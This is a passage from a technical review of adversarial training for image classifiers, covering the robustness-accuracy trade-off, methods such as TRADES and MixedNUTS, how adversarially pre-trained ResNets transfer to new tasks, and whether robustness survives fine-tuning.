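If an accurate and robust classifier exists, training must be failing to find it. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results point to poor generalisation as the reason. At an l-infinity budget of 0.031, their adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and about 93% under ten steps of PGD, so it was large enough to fit the training set robustly. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%.

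Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped on some datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout to a robust training method raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. So at least some of the loss in clean accuracy from robust training was avoidable.

According to Tsipras and colleagues, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions. In their setting, a classifier with unlimited data can be both robust and accurate. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues constructed another problem in which adversarial training overfits, and proposed robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026)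 credits such methods with improving the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that a version using only labelled data did not close the gap.

AdvXL, which was trained on a billion web images, is the best evidence that scale helps on ImageNet. Its largest model beats all 30 models in *VanillaBench* on both clean and robust accuracy. But that model is also very large, so the effect of more data can't be separated from the effect of model size.

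More training data can widen standard training's lead in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on growing portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. On small portions of MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, much as data augmentation would. As the training sets grew, standard training gave higher clean accuracy on all three datasets. A standard network can evidently use extra images to learn fragile patterns that adversarial training rules out. These datasets may be too small for the robust network to catch up.

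Network size is a better-supported explanation for part of the loss in clean accuracy on ImageNet, because Salman and colleagues changed the width while keeping the data and training recipe fixed. Making ResNet-50 four times as wide removed more than a third of the loss at an l2 budget of 3. A loss of 8.2 points remained, so width alone, at least up to that size, does not eliminate it.

### One radius for every image

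Ordinary adversarial training enforces the same robustness around every image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) that this is too much for some images. Their example is a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that a perturbation within the usual budget can make look like a deer. Training the network to label every image within that budget as a bird would make it mislabel real deer in the test set. The separation measurements miss such cases because the deer-like image need not be in the dataset.

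Their method gives each training image its own perturbation budget. After a warm-up with the same budget for every image, it attacks each image with a budget slightly larger than its last one. If the network still gives the right label, the budget grows. If not, the method tries the old budget and shrinks it if that attack also succeeds. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack go into training unperturbed.

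Balaji and colleagues compared this on ImageNet with training at a fixed l-infinity budget of 16/255. They used 1,000-step PGD attacks with random target classes, which reduce accuracy less than untargeted attacks would.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.80% | 0.64% | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
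| A budget for each image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Giving each training image its own perturbation budget recovered 11.7 of the 24.8 points of clean accuracy lost, but accuracy at 16/255 fell by 13.1 points. Training every image at a smaller fixed budget would also have raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness at 16/255, but the ImageNet comparison includes no such network. The CIFAR-10 evidence is stronger because Balaji and colleagues trained networks at eight fixed budgets, and individual budgets beat the resulting trade-off curve. On a wide ResNet, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.3%, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose slightly, from 44.8% to 46.5%. But accuracy against attacks made on a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%, so the gain in robustness is doubtful.

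*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains with perturbation budgets drawn at random from a range that includes zero. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained this way had 92.1% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training had 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm. The nine-point gain in clean accuracy is clear, but the difference in robustness is less certain because the two tests may not have used equally strong attacks.

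### TRADES

A simple way to regain clean accuracy is to put unmodified images back into each training batch. Tsipras and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 320/255 (about 1.25). With half the batch unmodified, clean accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 39.8% to 34.5%.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They split a network's robust error into two parts:

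robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but would mislabel after some perturbation of size at most ε. For MadryLab's ResNet-50 at an l2 budget of 3, natural error is 42.1% and boundary error under PGD is 22.8%, for a total of 64.9%.

Their method, TRADES, has a term in the loss for each part:

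L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The other penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, whether or not the predicted label is right. This pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the loss on the perturbed image. Raising 1/λ favours robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an l-infinity budget of 0.031, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%.

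TRADES lets the trainer choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but does not eliminate the trade-off. Later methods have improved the trade-off on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 90.8% clean accuracy and 50.8% under AutoAttack for a wide ResNet, compared with 84.3% and 51.8% for TRADES. Clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points while robust accuracy fell by one, which suggests that much of the drop in clean accuracy under TRADES came from the training method.

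Zhang and colleagues won a 2018 contest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with TRADES networks. Their mean l2 distance to a wrong label was 11.4% larger than the runner-up's. On the full ImageNet, however, Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES was unstable and did not converge. They blame its second term, which for many classes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

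Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of class i for the clean and perturbed images. With 1,000 classes, they argue, hundreds of very unlikely ones dominate the sum. This explanation is not conclusive, because each term is multiplied by pᵢ, which is tiny for those classes. The gradient with respect to the perturbed image's logit for class i is only qᵢ − pᵢ, which is also tiny when both probabilities are.

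Wu and colleagues' own method compares internal features instead of class probabilities. It trains a network to classify adversarially perturbed images while keeping their features close to those a fixed standard network produces for the clean images. At an l-infinity budget of 16/255, this raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.8% to 53.3%, and its accuracy under 1,000-step targeted PGD from 37.7% to 39.6%. The 2.5-point gain in clean accuracy is a small part of the roughly 25 points lost at that budget.

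Yang and colleagues successfully trained a classifier with TRADES on Restricted ImageNet. At an l-infinity budget of 0.005, standard training gave 93.5% clean accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while adversarial training gave 90.3% and 82.3%. TRADES with 1/λ = 1 gave 92.3% and 79.9%. It recovered about two of the three points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was 2.4 points lower.

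### Combining a standard and a robust network

Another approach keeps a standard network for its clean accuracy and adds a robust one for protection. *MixedNUTS* (2024) does this without training either network further. It adjusts the confidence of the robust network's outputs, then takes a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities.

Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the standard one 0.4. If an attack makes the standard network give a wrong class a probability of 1, it adds 0.4 to that class's total. The combined prediction is still correct if the robust network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which adds 0.54 to the correct class's total. On a clean photograph, the robust network may be wrong, giving a wrong class 0.5 and the correct one 0.3. If the standard network gives the correct class 0.9, the totals are 0.54 for the correct class and at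 most 0.34 for the wrong one. The method works when the robust network is confident about the images it classifies correctly and unsure about those it gets wrong. The transformation increases this difference in confidence, and its parameters are chosen by a search over candidate settings.

On RobustBench, the mixture has 81.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 58.5% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Its clean accuracy is the highest of the 30 models in *VanillaBench*. It is 2.7 points more accurate on clean images than the most robust of them, the MeanSparse version of Swin-L, but 3.6 points less accurate under attack. It also runs two networks, with 394.5 million parameters in total, for every image.

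## How adversarially pre-trained models perform on new tasks

Many people use an ImageNet classifier as a starting point for another task, such as telling aircraft models apart, for which they have only a few thousand photographs. This is called transfer learning. In fixed-feature transfer, the user freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. For a ResNet-50, the input to this layer is the 2,048 numbers (the features) that the network computes for each image. In full-network transfer, the user starts from the pre-trained weights and updates all of them, which takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

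In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) pre-trained 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and transferred each to 12 other datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks, both expressed as log odds, was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with full-network transfer. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so based on this correlation we would expect a ResNet-50 that has lost 13 points to it to transfer badly.

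But the rule holds only for networks trained with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly released networks instead, the fixed-feature correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four settings, including dropout and label smoothing (training the network to give the correct label slightly less than 100% probability). Together these settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but changed fixed-feature accuracy on new tasks by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks.

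### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues tested adversarial pre-training on a nearly identical set of 12 datasets. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the two wider versions of ResNet-50, each pre-trained in the standard way and at nine l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. For each dataset, they searched for the best network, l2 budget and learning rate, then repeated the transfer ten times with new random seeds. The table shows average clean accuracy on the new task.

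| New task | Training images | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: adversarial | Full network: standard | Full network: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Cars (196 models) | 8,144 | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 6,667 | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
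| Food (101 dishes) | 75,750 | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,030 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Birdsnap (500 birds) | 32,677 | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 15,420 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 2,040 | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
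| Pets (37 breeds) | 3,680 | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Textures (47 kinds) | 3,760 | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

With fixed features, adversarial pre-training did better on every dataset, though by less than a quarter of a point on flowers, pets and textures. The gains were far larger on the two CIFAR datasets than on the rest. Updating the whole network cut the CIFAR-100 gain from 21 points to three and left every other gain below 1.5 points.

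Full-network transfer showed no real difference on Cars, Aircraft, Flowers or Pets. For Cars and Aircraft, this may be because pre-training of any kind hardly matters. Kornblith and colleagues found that Inception v4 reached 92.7% on Cars from random weights and 93.3% from ImageNet weights, and 88.8% and 89.0% on Aircraft.

The search also favoured adversarial pre-training somewhat, because it tried nine adversarially trained versions of each network and only one standard version. The final ten trials used new seeds, which removes luck in the transfer training but not in the pre-training, since there seems to have been only one ImageNet network for each budget. The best standard and adversarially trained networks also sometimes had different architectures. On Aircraft, the best standard network was the small ResNet-18 and the best adversarially trained one was the quadruple-width ResNet-50.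 None of this could produce a 21-point gain, but it makes the gains of half a point hard to interpret.

Salman and colleagues also used pre-trained ResNet-50s in systems for object detection (drawing a box around each object) and instance segmentation (marking the exact pixels of each object). They compared one standard network with twelve adversarially trained ones on the PASCAL VOC detection dataset, and with three on each of two COCO tasks. The best adversarially trained network beat the standard one on all three tasks, but they show the margins only in charts. Their standard network was a slightly different version of ResNet-50 from the one the detection software was tuned for. The software's own baseline did worse than the best adversarially trained network on two tasks, but beat it on COCO detection by 0.07 points of average precision, the usual score for such systems.

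### The training budget that transfers best

The best training budget varies widely between tasks. The next table gives fixed-feature accuracy, with a ResNet-50 used in every column.

| New task | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 85.35% | 91.10% | 92.86% | 94.77% | 94.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 65.61% | 74.18% | 77.14% | 79.43% | 78.20% |
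| Aircraft | 37.27% | 38.79% | 41.64% | 41.83% | 39.32% | 37.65% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 90.54% | 91.04% | 91.07% | 87.43% | 84.35% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 49.19% | 47.48% | 45.38% | 37.10% | 30.95% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.05% | 89.57% | 87.84% | 82.54% | 76.69% |
| Food | 65.49% | 65.02% | 64.23% | 62.86% | 58.90% | 55.77% |

Salman and colleagues report that the best perturbation budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that budgets about ten times smaller tend to work better on other datasets. The CIFAR-100 figure matches their full-network results, where 1 was best for most networks, but with fixed features all four networks did best at 3.

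A budget of 0.1 is about the size of the median perturbation that fools a standard ResNet-50, and it allows an average change of only 0.07 of a grey level per value. So the networks that transfer best to ordinary photographs are often only weakly robust. A user who picks a ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 3 for its robustness, and then freezes it, loses eight points on Pets and eleven on Birdsnap.

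Updating the whole network doesn't fully fix this. In a separate test, Salman and colleagues compared adversarially pre-trained versions of six other network designs, all with a budget of 3, with their standard versions. The adversarially pre-trained versions of all six were more accurate on both CIFAR datasets but less accurate on Pets, Flowers, Cars and Caltech-256. For DenseNet-161, the most accurate of the six on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 94.55% to 91.85% on Pets and from 97.93% to 95.77% on Flowers, but rose from 86.53% to 88.65% on CIFAR-100.

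Salman and colleagues suggest that two opposing effects explain the varying results. Networks transfer better with higher ImageNet accuracy if robustness is held fixed, and with greater robustness if ImageNet accuracy is held fixed. The six designs support the first effect. Among the versions trained at a budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% among the standard versions. On Pets and Cars, it explained less of the variation among the robust versions than among the standard ones, but with only six designs such differences mean little.

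Their tables also allow a rough check of whether robustness helps transfer when ImageNet accuracy is equal. The standard ResNet-50 and the quadruple-width network trained at a budget of 1 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.80% and 75.51%. With fixed features, the robust network did clearly better on seven of the 12 datasets, including Aircraft, where it scored 43.4% to the standard network's 37.3%. The two tied on Food, and the standard network did better on Birdsnap, Flowers, Pets and textures. These results suggest that robustness helps on most of the tasks, although the robust network was also much wider.

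### Why image resolution matters

Salman and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images, which are only 32 pixels on a side, to ImageNet size before transfer, and they suspected that this explained why high budgets suit CIFAR. Suppose two classes differ only in one colour value, 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Without enlargement, a network trained to ignore every change up to a norm of 3 should ignore this difference, and a new final layer can't recover information that the frozen network has discarded. Enlargement makes l2 distances about seven times as long, so the difference has a norm of about 3.5 and the network no longer has to ignore it.

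To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. With these images, the best training budget for a ResNet-50 with fixed features was 1 or 3 on 11 of the datasets and 5 on the textures dataset. On Pets, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 54.0% for the standard network, but only from 82.5% to 69.4% for the network trained at a budget of 3.

The result shows that resolution matters, but it doesn't fit the explanation very well. Shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again only removes detail, so it can't move the classes further apart. A simpler reading is that the standard network's features depend on fine detail, which the blurred images lack, while the robust network's features depend more on coarse shapes and colours. That would also explain the large gains on CIFAR, whose enlarged images are already blurry.

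A standard network can learn to classify images without fine detail if training can update all its weights. With full-network transfer on the shrunken Pets images, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 beat the standard one by only 1.4 points, 83.7% to 82.3%.

### Width, and a jump at a tiny budget

Salman and colleagues report that robust networks transfer better as they get wider, while the transfer performance of standard networks levels off or gets worse. An earlier study also found that widening standard networks hurt transfer. The fixed-feature results for three widths of ResNet-50 make the contrast harder to interpret.

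| New task | Training budget | ResNet-50 | Double width | Quadruple width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 57.94% | 60.14% | 57.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 60.06% | 59.52% | 72.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 79.43% | 80.61% | 81.08% |
| Food | 0 | 65.49% | 65.80% | 65.04% |
| Food | 0.01 | 65.39% | 64.06% | 69.26% |
| Food | 3 | 58.90% | 59.19% | 60.48% |

At a budget of 3, accuracy rises steadily with width, by one or two points in all. But most of the quadruple-width network's advantage over its standard version appears at a budget of 0.01, about a ninth of the median distance that fools a standard ResNet-50. Pre-training at that budget raised the network's CIFAR-100 accuracy by 15 points but barely changed its ImageNet accuracy, which was 78.02%, compared with 77.91% for the standard version. The two narrower networks showed no such jump on CIFAR-100.

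So little robustness seems unlikely to have produced so large a gain at one width and almost none at the others. The standard quadruple-width network may have differed from the others in some other way. The cause is unclear because Salman and colleagues used the same procedure for all their networks, but training that network again with a different random seed would show whether it performed poorly by chance.

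The quadruple-width network supplies many of the best results in the 12-dataset comparison. Choosing the best budget raised the plain ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy by 0.8 points on Birdsnap, 0.5 on Food and 0.1 on SUN397. The quadruple-width network gained 5.3, 4.2 and 2.8 points, and it already reached these gains at a budget of 0.01. The CIFAR gains, by contrast, are large at every width and grow with the budget.

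### When the new task has few images

People often use transfer learning because they have few labelled images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) measured how the benefit of adversarial pre-training depends on the number of labelled images. They took MadryLab's standard ResNet-50 and the one adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 3, and retrained the last three residual blocks and the final layer of each on as few as 100 images. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the standard network and the figure after it is for the adversarially trained network. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. The last column is for a network trained only on the new task, from random weights.

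| New task | 100 images | 400 images | 1,600 images | All images | No pre-training, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% → 51.9% | 66.8% → 71.7% | 79.7% → 83.8% | 95.4% → 95.9% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% → 8.5% | 18.6% → 21.7% | 37.9% → 45.6% | 78.5% → 79.2% | 79.4% |
| SVHN | 23.5% → 37.9% | 37.3% → 62.0% | 62.1% → 77.8% | 95.3% → 96.0% | 96.5% |
| KMNIST | 34.3% → 51.8% | 52.5% → 71.7% | 74.1% → 85.0% | 98.1% → 98.4% | 99.0% |
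| MNIST | 68.7% → 83.8% | 88.1% → 94.3% | 94.5% → 97.1% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.1% → 71.8% | 78.8% → 82.1% | 85.4% → 87.6% | 94.5% → 94.7% | 94.0% |

With a few hundred images, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy by up to 25 points. With the full datasets, the gain was less than one point, and a network with no pre-training did better on four of the six tasks. The largest gains came on house numbers and handwritten characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

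All six datasets consist of small images that Utrera and colleagues enlarged, and high training budgets also worked best on such images for Salman and colleagues. The six results therefore don't show that a budget of 3 helps with a few hundred ordinary photographs. Results on Flowers and Pets suggest that it doesn't. Both datasets have fewer than 4,000 training images, and a ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 3 did worse on them than a standard one. Utrera and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary photographs with Caltech-101, which has about 30 training images per class, but they first either reduced the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels or filtered out the finest detail. The robust network did 4.6 points better in both cases.

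The two studies seem to disagree about CIFAR, but both results are consistent with an intermediate budget working best. Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR needs the largest budgets, while Utrera and colleagues argue that it needs smaller ones than other datasets, because an l-infinity budget of 4/255 transferred better than 8/255. But 4/255 already allows an l2 norm of about 6, which is above the l2 range that Salman and colleagues tested, and CIFAR accuracy had begun to fall at the top of that range. When Salman and colleagues tried l-infinity training, a ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 55.6% to 77.2% at 4/255 and fell to 76.7% at 8/255.

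One earlier paper, cited by Utrera and colleagues, found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its ImageNet network, trained at an l-infinity budget of 5 (presumably in grey levels), was less accurate on both than a standard one. Utrera and colleagues suggest that their own result was better because they used l2 training. That can't be the whole reason, since the l-infinity networks trained at 4/255 in both 2020 studies also beat standard ones on CIFAR.

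All of this evidence comes from convolutional networks pre-trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. It does not show whether the advantage holds for transformers, for networks pre-trained on a billion web images, or for those trained without labels. The gain could well be smaller without labels, because Li and colleagues found that networks trained this way rely less on the faint patterns that adversarial training removes. Answering this would require comparing standard and adversarially trained models of the same size, pre-trained on the same data and transferred to the same tasks. ΔCLIP's lead on paintings and toys does not settle it, because that lead is over earlier robust models rather than a matched standard model.

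### Features that people can recognise

The usual explanation for the gains is that adversarial training gives a network features closer to those people use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, reason that people ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them has to rely on evidence that people might also use. They tested this on ResNet-50s by reconstructing images from the networks' features.

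Engstrom and colleagues used the same search that Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild training images. It starts from one photograph, x₁, and looks for the change δ that brings its features closest to those of a second photograph, x₂. With a standard network, the search succeeds almost at once, and the result still looks like x₁. Two pictures with nothing visible in common can therefore have nearly the same features. With an adversarially trained network, the result looks like x₂, even when the search starts from random noise or x₂ shows a kind of object that wasn't in the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the norm of δ, they couldn't get close to the features of x₂ until the limit was far larger than the training budget. Adversarial training therefore changes the features well beyond the small ball in which it enforces robustness.

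They also followed the gradient of a single feature, changing an image to make that feature as large as possible. In a standard network this usually produces patterns that mean nothing to a person. In a robust network it produces something recognisable, such as stripes or red limbs, and a given feature produces the same thing whatever the starting image. Other researchers had obtained clearer pictures from standard networks by adding rules about what images should look like, but this makes it difficult to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the rules.

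In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to reconstruct images from a network's features. The reconstructions were better with a robust network's features than with a standard network's.

Robust and standard networks also differ in how they handle texture. Stylized ImageNet contains photographs repainted in the style of artworks, with their shapes kept but their original textures destroyed. After retraining on these pictures, Utrera and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 reached 64.2% accuracy and the standard one 36.1%. But ignoring texture doesn't seem to be enough for good transfer. Salman and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on Stylized ImageNet transferred worse than adversarially trained ones to every dataset they compared.

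Utrera and colleagues also estimated which training images most influenced each prediction after transfer to CIFAR-10. They used influence functions, which approximate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image were given slightly more weight in training. For the robust network, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the standard network. This shows that the robust network groups images by class more cleanly, though it may not do so for the reasons a person would.

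These findings do not prove that recognisable features cause better transfer. If likeness to human vision were all that mattered, transfer should keep improving as robustness grows, but on most ordinary photographs it peaks at a tiny training budget and then falls. Salman and colleagues can answer that the loss of ImageNet accuracy hides the benefit. They say that why robust networks transfer well is still an open problem.

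*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) offers a less specific explanation, treating adversarial training as one of many forms of regularisation (constraints on what a network can learn). It proves an inequality in which stronger regularisation of the feature layers gives better relative transfer. In its experiments with other forms of regularisation and with data augmentation, robustness and transfer sometimes moved in opposite directions. Utrera and colleagues' control partly fits this view. Pre-training with random noise limited to a norm of 3 also improved transfer, though less than adversarial training did, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about two points. But the kind of regularisation must matter, because dropout and label smoothing made Kornblith and colleagues' fixed features worse.

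### Whether robust networks agree with each other and with people

If adversarial training led every network to the features people use, robust networks should also resemble each other. Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that they do, whatever their design or starting weights. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this on Salman and colleagues' ImageNet networks and on networks they themselves trained on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

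On the full ImageNet, the features of different networks became more alike on all four similarity measures as the l2 training budget rose from 0 to 3. The trend was less consistent on the two smaller datasets, where only one measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours, showed a reliable increase.

Klabunde and colleagues also repeated the inversion experiment across networks. They built an image to match one network's features for a photograph, then gave it to another network. The more robust the networks were, the more similarly they responded, and this held on all three datasets. Robust networks evidently have more in common with each other in the visible patterns they rely on than standard networks do.

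On ordinary ImageNet photographs, though, two robust networks gave the same label less often as the perturbation budget used in training rose, and their lower accuracy doesn't fully account for this. Most of the disagreement arose in the final layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer and trained the new one on ImageNet for 30 epochs, the robust networks agreed with each other more than standard networks do, apart from pairs that included ResNet-18. Transfer learning discards the original final layer, so a new task doesn't use the part that varies most between robust networks.

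A robust ResNet-50 has something in common with human vision, since Gaziv and colleagues used one to perturb photographs in ways that changed what people saw. But on the generated pictures that Reznik and colleagues used, 17 robust networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The networks agreed with each other on only 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as they agreed with people, so they did not share a non-human way of sorting them either.

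Reznik and colleagues found no sign that more robust networks agree more with people. Across the 17 networks, agreement ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and had no significant correlation with accuracy under PGD, clean accuracy or size. All 17 were highly robust, so the comparison can't show whether robust networks agree with people more than standard ones do. An earlier study that Reznik and colleagues cite compared robust networks with standard ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and people tended to side with the robust network.

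A ResNet-101 was the least robust of the four networks used to make the pictures. On pictures designed to make the other networks disagree, it agreed with people significantly more often than the most robust network, Swin-L, did.

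## Whether robustness survives fine-tuning

A network that is robust on ImageNet may lose that robustness when a user adapts it to a new task. Whether it does depends mainly on which weights the user updates and whether the new training images include adversarial ones. Most of the experiments use the l-infinity norm, so the accuracies below are for l-infinity attacks unless stated otherwise.

### What a frozen network passes on

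Let g(x) be the features of an image x and W the weights of the new final layer, so that the logits are Wg(x). A perturbation δ then changes the logits by W(g(x + δ) − g(x)), which gives the bound

‖change in logits‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. When the user freezes the network, pre-training has already settled how far an attacker can move the features. If they hardly move, a final layer with moderate weights can't make the logits move much, even if it has only seen clean images.

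Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a version of this for labels. The predicted class y stays the same if, for every other class j, the features move by no more than the gap between the logits of y and j divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖. Here W_y and W_j are the rows of W for the two classes. This is the flat-border distance again, measured between features instead of pixels. If the gap is 4 and the row difference has norm 2, the features can move by 2 without the prediction changing from y to j.

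The average distance an attacker can move the features can be measured on unlabelled images, before any transfer. Nern and colleagues found an average of 1.27 on ImageNet for a robust ImageNet network. The table gives the figures for three new tasks, with only the last layer retrained.

| New task | Average feature change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
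| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0% |

The features are stable on images like those in pre-training but much less stable on small images enlarged to ImageNet size. The bound is also very loose. For CIFAR-10, it allows the average loss to rise by about 60, but the attack raised it by only 4.1. The bound isn't a certificate in practice either, because an attack gives only a lower limit on how far the features can move.

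### Retraining the last layer for CIFAR

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet using free adversarial training at a budget of 5/255. Its ImageNet accuracy was 59.05% on clean images and about 27% under 20-step PGD at the same budget. They froze the network and trained a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR images, using only clean examples.

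| Frozen ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, PGD at 5/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100, PGD at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.49% | 0.01% | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| Robust | 88.33% | 22.66% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

The new CIFAR-10 classifier gained some robustness without being trained on adversarial images. Shafahi and colleagues say it kept most of the original 27%, which is a little generous because about 46% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly under attack on ImageNet, but only about 26% were on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images gave 53.11%.

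They also replaced the single new layer with several. With five hidden layers on top of the standard network, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 rose to 6.61%. This increase came from masked gradients, since an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss brought accuracy back to 0.00%. The layers on top of the robust network stayed robust under the same attack.

Shafahi and colleagues' clean accuracies conflict with the later results of Salman and colleagues, who found that robust networks transfer much better than standard ones to both CIFAR datasets. More than half of the disagreement comes from the standard networks. Salman and colleagues' frozen standard ResNet-50 scored 11 points lower than Shafahi and colleagues' on CIFAR-10 and 15 points lower on CIFAR-100. Minor ImageNet training settings, like those Kornblith and colleagues identified, may explain this. The robust networks also differed. Shafahi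 and colleagues used a single network, trained with a method that uses less compute, which was about five points less accurate on ImageNet than Salman and colleagues' network at 4/255. Salman and colleagues could pick the best network from many perturbation budgets. Nobody seems to have tested these differences one at a time.

### How clean training erases robustness

To find which layers robustness depends on, Shafahi and colleagues divided wide ResNets adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks. They reset the last block and retrained it on clean images, then did the same with the last two, and so on. Retraining only the last layers did not hurt robustness and even improved it slightly, but accuracy under PGD at 8/255 dropped suddenly as they unfroze more blocks.

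This is to be expected, because clean training again rewards the faint patterns that adversarial training had suppressed.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, give a sharper comparison by fine-tuning a robust Swin transformer on Caltech-256, a dataset of ordinary photographs, with either clean or adversarial training. Their figures imply that training only the last layer on clean images kept about 47% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Updating every weight on clean images left less than 1%.

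Standard networks lose what little robustness they have in a similar way. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked a standard vision transformer during clean fine-tuning on Caltech-256. Its accuracy under PGD attacks of only 1/255 rose to about 25% by step 400 as it learned the task, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to around 90%.

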